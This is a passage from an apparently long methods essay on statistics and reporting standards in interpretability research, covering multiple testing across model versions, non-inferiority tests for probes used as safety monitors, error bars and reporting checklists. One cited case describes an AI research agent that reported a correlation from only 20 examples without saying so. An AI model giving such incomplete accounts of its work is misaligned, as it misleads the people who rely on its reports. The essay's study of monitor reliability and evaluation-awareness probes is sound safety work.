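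**A hierarchical model** corrects the estimates instead of the p-values by treating the ten true AUROCs as draws from one distribution. The measured scores have a mean of 0.884 and a standard deviation of 0.029. Subtracting the variance due to noise leaves a standard deviation of about 0.022 between versions. Each estimate keeps roughly 54% of its distance from the mean, which is the share of the variance not due to noise. The typical error falls from 0.015 to 0.013. If all ten versions had the same true AUROC, the model would usually pull the lowest estimate most of the way back to 0.90.

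It also pulls real drops towards the mean, so the estimate for version 9 moves from 0.849, which was almost exactly right, to 0.865. With only ten versions, the model estimates the strength of this pull poorly, because the true standard deviation between versions could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.05.

One invented series can't show which method is best. For a safety monitor, where a missed drop may do more harm than a false alarm, retesting is an attractive alternative. A developer can flag every version with p below 0.05 and test the flagged ones again on fresh items. Over ten unchanged versions, the chance that any is flagged both times is 2.5%, and a true drop of 0.05 is flagged both times 64% of the time. Both figures are better than Bonferroni's. Only the flagged versions need extra items.

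### Related versions and one test set

The 40% figure assumes independent tests, but researchers usually compare every new version with the same old version. If the old version's measured score was too high by luck, all ten comparisons are biased towards a drop. If the scores have independent errors with equal variance, any two of the ten differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.5, so when they occur, there tend to be more of them. Robertson and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical trials that compare a stream of new drugs with one control group.

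Correlation between the tests affects each remedy differently. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation but are stricter than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid for one-sided tests whose errors are positively correlated, as here. Most proofs for online false discovery rate control assume independent tests, so its guarantee is less certain. A hierarchical model needs an extra term for the shared error. Without that term, it counts the shared error as a change in the average and underestimates how much the versions differ.

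A real drop in AUROC can also persist across versions. If it first appears in version 4 and lasts through version 10, any flags on those seven versions would reflect the same drop. A statistical model that lets the AUROC drift from each version to the next would suit such a series better than one that ignores the order of the versions.

Researchers who use the same test set for years also risk gradually adapting their methods to its quirks. If the models are fixed in advance, the possible error grows slowly with the number of models tested. With a standard error of 0.02, an interval of ±0.039 covers the error for one version 95% of the time. Covering all the errors at once with the same probability takes ±0.056 for ten versions and ±0.070 for a hundred. If each new design depends on earlier scores, the possible error grows much faster, in the worst case with the square root of the number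 of designs.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer a reason why the worst case seems rare. They compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for almost a decade. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Similar models get the same items right by chance, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a misleadingly high score than testing as many dissimilar ones. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set.

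The same should hold for similar probes. If a researcher tries 20 equally good redesigns and keeps the best, its score will be too high by 0.037 on average when the errors are independent, but by 0.017 when they have a correlation of 0.8. Even 0.017 is large compared with the gains that many probe papers report. Probe studies also often have only a few hundred items, far fewer than the 50,000 images in ImageNet's test set.

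### Showing that a method still works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". A drop within the margin of error can still be real. That test measured behavior, but the same caution applies to probes. With a standard error of 0.02, a true drop of 0.03 is significant only 44% of the time, and 14% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for ten versions. With less data, a researcher is more likely to find no significant drop even when there is one.

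A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so that the researcher has to rule out an unacceptable drop:

1. Before testing, fix a margin Δ, the largest drop that would be acceptable in use.
2. Measure the change d (new AUROC minus old) on the same items, with its standard error SE.
3. Conclude that the method still works well enough if d − 1.645 · SE is above −Δ.

Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.89 on 200 positives and 200 negatives. Each score has a standard error of about 0.016. If both versions are tested on the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the change is 0.010. The lower bound is then −0.010 − 1.645 × 0.010, or about −0.027, which is within the margin, so the new version passes. With different items for each version, the standard error would be 0.023 and the bound −0.047, so the new version would fail.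 The drop isn't significant in either case, but only the paired comparison supports the claim that the probe still works.

A stricter margin needs more data. In this example, an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed requires about 630 items with a margin of 0.02 and about 2,500 with a margin of 0.01.

Whether the results of Tsatsos demonstrate equivalence depends on the margin. None of the four reasoning models had a significant drop, and the lower ends of their 95% intervals were −0.045, −0.034, −0.014 and −0.006. All four would pass with a margin of 0.05, the size of drop that Duan counts as large, but only two would pass with a margin of 0.02. Tsatsos fixed no margin and rightly calls the results "not demonstrated equivalence", adding that the intervals are somewhat too narrow because the training sets behind them overlap. Choosing 0.05 now would defeat the purpose of a margin,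 which should be set before the results are known.

The margin also has to apply to the quantities that matter, which for a deployed monitor are the false-positive rate and the detection rate at the threshold in use. Shire and Kim's Mistral probe lost so little AUROC that it would probably pass with a margin of 0.02, yet it flagged 15 times as many harmless prompts.

In a long series, researchers should compare each version with the original, not with its predecessor. Ten successive drops of 0.01 could each fall within a margin of 0.03 and still add up to 0.10. A claim that the method works in all ten versions needs no correction for multiple testing, because every test has to pass and one false positive can't establish the claim. But requiring every test to pass lowers statistical power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires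 a chance of about 98% for each version.

### When every estimate is reported

Some statisticians object to any correction for multiple testing. A 95% interval for version 4 means the same thing whether the developer tested one version or ten, and it seems odd that evidence about version 4 should weaken because someone later tested version 10. On this view, researchers should report every estimate with its interval and let readers judge.

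Testing one model version after another works if the researchers fix the set of tests in advance, publish all of them, and treat each version as a separate question. About one interval in 20 will then miss the true value, and readers will know how many intervals there are. Shire and Kim come close to this standard. They list all 137 entries in their registry of analyses, including the predictions that failed, and label results without a registered prediction as descriptive.

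Reporting every result isn't enough if somebody then singles one out. A headline about the worst of ten versions, or a rule that blocks a release after any p-value below 0.05, brings back the 40% chance of a false alarm, even if a table lists the other nine results. Singling out the most extreme result isn't always misleading, though. The rise from 1.01% to 15.12% was the largest of 18 results, but Shire and Kim repeatedly re-split the harmless prompts into those that set the threshold and those that tested it, and the rate rose at least tenfold in nearly every split. Choosing the largest of 18 results can't plausibly explain an increase that large.

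## What a paper should report

Shire and Kim's registry lets readers see how many analyses were run for each headline number. Interpretability has no common standard that would lead other researchers to report this. In November, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) listed established reporting practices among the things the field still needs. However, proposals for circuits, benchmarks and machine learning in general already contain parts of a standard.

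### Existing proposals

The most specific proposal for interpretability concerns circuits. After finding that circuits change a lot when they resample the prompts, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and report the average Jaccard index between the circuits and how much their error varies
- justify their settings, ideally by showing how the circuit changes under other settings
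- vary the strength of the intervention, such as the amount of noise they add to a prompt, instead of relying on one kind of corruption

They tentatively ask for an average index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. The proposal doesn't cover other models or pretraining seeds.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, would rather develop guidelines through a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results. Their example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the two studies impossible to compare.

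For benchmark scores, Miller recommends a table with the number of questions, the number of clusters, and the standard error in parentheses under each score. A second table compares pairs of models, with the difference, its 95% confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. This format would suit two probes tested on the same statements. But it is meant for comparing two particular models, so it doesn't report uncertainty about whether a result holds for other models.

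*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to filling that gap. It is a 32-item checklist for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question. Authors state which population their claim is about, what they sampled from, what they excluded and why, how they tuned and selected their final model, and where they don't expect the findings to hold. The checklist excludes research on machine learning methods because such work usually makes no claim about a population. By that reasoning, a claim that a finding holds across language models should be in scope. Researchers making such a claim would have to answer some items twice, once for their test statements and once for their models.

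The most widely used checklist is probably the one that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires with every submission. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces its instructions on error bars. Authors should state which factors of variability the bars capture, explain how they calculated them, and say whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. The examples of these factors include the train/test split and the initialization, but not the choice of language model. A paper can therefore follow the instructions even if its error bars don't capture any differences between models.

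Authors can also answer without giving much information. The whole justification in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) is that all error bars are much smaller than the effects and all effects are significant, so readers have to search the paper to find out what the bars capture. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the more useful answer that it reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

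### How often papers report uncertainty

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran statistical tests, a figure often cited in this debate. They selected the 445 from about 46,000 papers from six conferences, keeping those that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

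Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. They later shorten this to "any statistical testing", but the 16% includes papers with error bars and no test, so the share that ran a test may be lower. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers read 46 of the papers and their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2024 or earlier and are about benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence about interpretability research.

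Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited interpretability papers for a different omission, the assumptions behind causal claims. One such assumption is that patching one part of a circuit doesn't activate a parallel one. None of the ten well-known papers they read had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no such section.

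The larger audit adds very little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can hardly show whether a paper has a particular section. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and don't claim to estimate how common the omission is. Even if the ten were a random sample, zero out of ten would be compatible with a true share of up to 26%. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many interpretability papers report seeds, intervals or dropped models. The cases in earlier sections show that omissions occur and can matter, but not how often.

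### A standard for claims across models

The table draws on existing proposals and on the problems described in earlier sections. It is meant for papers that claim a finding holds beyond the models tested.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The population the claim is about, and where the finding may not hold | Otherwise nobody can tell whether a failure in a new model contradicts the claim |
| How the researchers chose the models, and which ones they dropped, when and why | Dropping a family that doesn't fit makes a false trend more likely |
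| The result for every model | An average can hide losses in most models, and readers can't check an interval without the individual results |
| The number of probe seeds and of pretraining seeds, separately | A result can be stable when researchers refit the probe but not when they retrain the model |
| The number of test items and clusters, and whether the score uses all of them | Related items carry less information than their number suggests |
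| An interval for each main result, with its type and the variation it covers | The number after a ± sign can differ more than tenfold between types |
| How many layers, settings and prompts the researchers searched, and on which data | The best of many noisy scores is usually too high |
| A null control that repeats the whole analysis, including the search | An artifact can appear in every model |
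| What the researchers fixed before seeing results, and what they changed later | A pattern found afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful prediction |
| Why the score measures the property in question | A precise score is no help if the probe detects something else |

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) shows why the number of examples matters. An AI research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit it had found. When a second system repeated the work on the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The first agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. If it calculated the correlation across examples, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.31 to 0.85, so readers needed the number of examples to judge that score.

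Reporting how many settings the researchers tried is an older idea. Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that papers report the best score to expect from a given amount of tuning. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues) then showed that the formula for this expected score was biased. Publishing the score of every setting is safer, since readers can then apply whichever correction they trust.

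Researchers usually show what they fixed in advance through preregistration. Before running the analysis, they post a dated plan that lists the models, the rule for choosing a layer, the main score, and the reasons they would drop a model. They can still depart from the plan, but readers will see where they did. In the original study of evaluation awareness, a contamination rule written beforehand would have settled whether Qwen belonged in the main analysis.

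A plan offers less protection when the models and test items are already public, because the researchers may have seen related results before writing it. Models released after the plan's date are a better test, since their results can't have influenced it. Preregistration doesn't have to be compulsory. In *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) agrees with another commentator who finds it valuable but wouldn't require it. Most papers could state what the researchers decided in advance, even if they decided nothing.

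### Less for exploration, more for safety

Ten items are too many for a first look at one model. An exploratory paper that limits its claims to that model could report just:

- the exact model and version
- the number of test items and clusters
- how many models, layers and settings the researchers tried before they got the result
- whether they chose the layer on the same items they report
- one null control

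The number of attempts is the easiest of these to leave out and one of the most important.

NeurIPS (2026) provides a precedent for adjusting requirements to the type of paper. It has separate reviewing guidelines for several types of contribution, including negative results and highly novel ideas that no single paper could fully validate.

A developer who relies on a probe to monitor a deployed model needs all ten items and a few more:

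- results on the exact version that the developer will deploy
- the false-positive rate and the detection rate at the threshold in use
- the largest acceptable drop in performance, fixed before testing
- a repeat of the main result by someone outside the team

The population here is the future inputs to the deployed model, so the test items should resemble those inputs as closely as possible.

### "Our probe generalizes across 12 models"

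Suppose researchers write in a paper's abstract that they developed a new probe for false statements and compared it with a standard linear probe in 12 open models, three from each of four families. They tested both probes on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, each about a different fact.

| Family | Size (billions of parameters) | Standard probe | New probe | AUROC gain | 95% interval, test items only |
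|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.06 | ±0.014 |
| A | 8 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.07 | ±0.013 |
| A | 70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.05 | ±0.011 |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | ±0.014 |
| B | 9 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.05 | ±0.013 |
| B | 27 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 | ±0.012 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 | ±0.014 |
| C | 7 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.04 | ±0.013 |
| C | 32 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.03 | ±0.012 |
| D | 3 | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.02 | ±0.014 |
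| D | 8 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | ±0.013 |
| D | 14 | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 | ±0.012 |

A note under the table would give the remaining details. The researchers fixed the list of models and the rule for choosing a layer before starting. They searched every layer of each model and chose one using separate validation statements. They used three probe seeds per model, and each model has only one pretraining run. With shuffled labels, no AUROC exceeded 0.54 in 20 repeats per model. They had planned to test a 400-billion-parameter model from family A, but it didn't fit in memory.

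The average gain is 0.03. If the 12 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.01 to 0.05, and the gain would be significant. But the gains are similar within each family and differ between families. Averaging within families first gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.08. The data therefore support this version of the sentence:

> We refitted our probe in 12 open models from four families (1 to 70 billion parameters). It beat a standard linear probe in all nine models from three of the families, by 0.02 to 0.07 AUROC, but in none of the three models from the fourth. The average gain was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.08, treating families as independent).

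"Generalizes" may mean only that the probe detects false statements better than chance. In that case, the table supports a more positive conclusion, because the probe did so in all 12 models, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.86. Readers can't tell from the word alone which of the two claims the paper makes.

The same gains also show why error bars need labels. A paper could report the average as 0.03 plus or minus any of these numbers:

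| Number after the ± sign | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the average, treating models as independent | 0.008 |
| 95% confidence interval, treating models as independent | 0.018 |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.028 |
| 95% confidence interval, treating families as independent | 0.047 |
| 95% prediction interval for one model from a new family | 0.11 |

Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies mostly plot error bars that extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but people tend to read it as almost certain to do so. If two of these bars are equally long and just touch, and their errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a p-value of 0.16. If the bars are 95% confidence intervals instead, the p-value is 0.006.

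Arawjo recommends 95% intervals with a clear label, and notes that many published charts lack such a label. For instance, one label from Anthropic reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. For claims across models, the label also has to state what varied. A 95% interval over test items is correct in itself, but it makes a claim about models in general look much more certain than it is.

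### Compute cost and closed models

Most of the ten items take almost no effort to report, because researchers already know how many models they tried and how many layers they searched. The statistics take little effort too. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that calculates clustered and paired intervals from standard evaluation output, using decades-old methods. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR conference, also argues that the tools exist and that researchers use them unevenly.

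Even the 100 resamples that Méloux and colleagues recommend can take little compute. Edge attribution patching gives each edge a score on each prompt. If researchers save those scores, they can resample the prompts and select a new circuit without running the model again. They need new runs only to measure each circuit's error. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the scores come to about 32 million numbers, which fit on a laptop.

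Few groups can retrain a large language model with several seeds, and larger models may not fit on their hardware. NeurIPS guidance, reproduced in *Paper information checklist*, allows authors to omit error bars that would be too expensive to calculate. Expense is a good reason to use only one pretraining seed but a poor reason to use only one probe seed, and in both cases the paper can still report how many seeds it used. Trott adds that researchers who need several seeds can use model families such as Pythia, and that generalization is still important even though it is hard to study.

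Outsiders can't refit a probe on a closed model without access to its activations, but the developer could still publish the probe's score and the correct label for every test item. For 2,000 statements, this would be a short file that reveals very little about the model's weights. Outsiders could then recalculate the AUROC, its confidence interval and any paired comparison, though they couldn't check how the developer chose the probe or the layer.

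### Arbitrary thresholds

A fixed cutoff can be misleading even if everyone accepts it. With a Jaccard index threshold of 0.8, two circuits with ten edges each pass if they differ in at most one edge, but two circuits with five edges each pass only if they are identical. A circuit with a single edge can pass easily, as GPT-2 small's did for subject-verb agreement.

Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance* uses similar cutoffs for a check that repeats an evaluation with 20 random selections of prompts. Its guidance is to trust a result from one selection if the standard deviation is below 2% of the average score. For a score of 0.90, that allows a standard deviation of almost 0.018, nearly as large as many of the gains reported in probe papers. The check also tests whether the better of two circuits changes with the selection, which is more informative for a comparison.

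Papers should report the number itself rather than label the result "stable" or "unstable". A threshold is useful when someone has to make a decision, and it should be based on what that decision requires. For example, a team that can review 100 flagged conversations a day can use that limit to work out the highest false-positive rate it can handle.

### Discovery and poor measures

A more serious objection is that formal requirements take time away from finding new things. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) describes how the NeurIPS question on error bars grew from one sentence in 2023 to a long set of rules in 2024, and calls this "statistics creep". Recht would mandate only stronger norms for sharing code, data and models. Sharing these would also achieve much of what the reporting standard is meant to achieve, because others could then calculate any intervals the paper left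 out. But they couldn't see which models the researchers had dropped or how many layers they had tried unless the shared files included the failed attempts.

Lan and colleagues answer a similar objection by proposing minimal guidelines that can be revised and that leave everything else to researchers. The short list for exploratory work follows the same idea.

Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors do. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of NeurIPS, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019, the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing both, and the proportion rose above 75%. Other changes between the two years may have contributed, and it is much easier to check whether a paper comes with code than whether its error bars are right.

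Lan and colleagues warn that completing a checklist can also give a false sense of rigor, as do Lin and Liu. A study of evaluation awareness could test 30 models from ten families, preregister its analysis, and report every seed and interval correctly. If its test prompts were all multiple-choice questions and its deployment prompts were all casual requests, the result might still show only that the probe detects formatting. Bean and colleagues found that just over half of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

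This is why the standard includes a reason for the choice of score, although this is also the easiest item to fill with a stock phrase. The reason is harder to fake if the paper names the most plausible alternative explanation and reports a test of it. For evaluation awareness, that test could be Devbunova's, which uses rewritten user requests.
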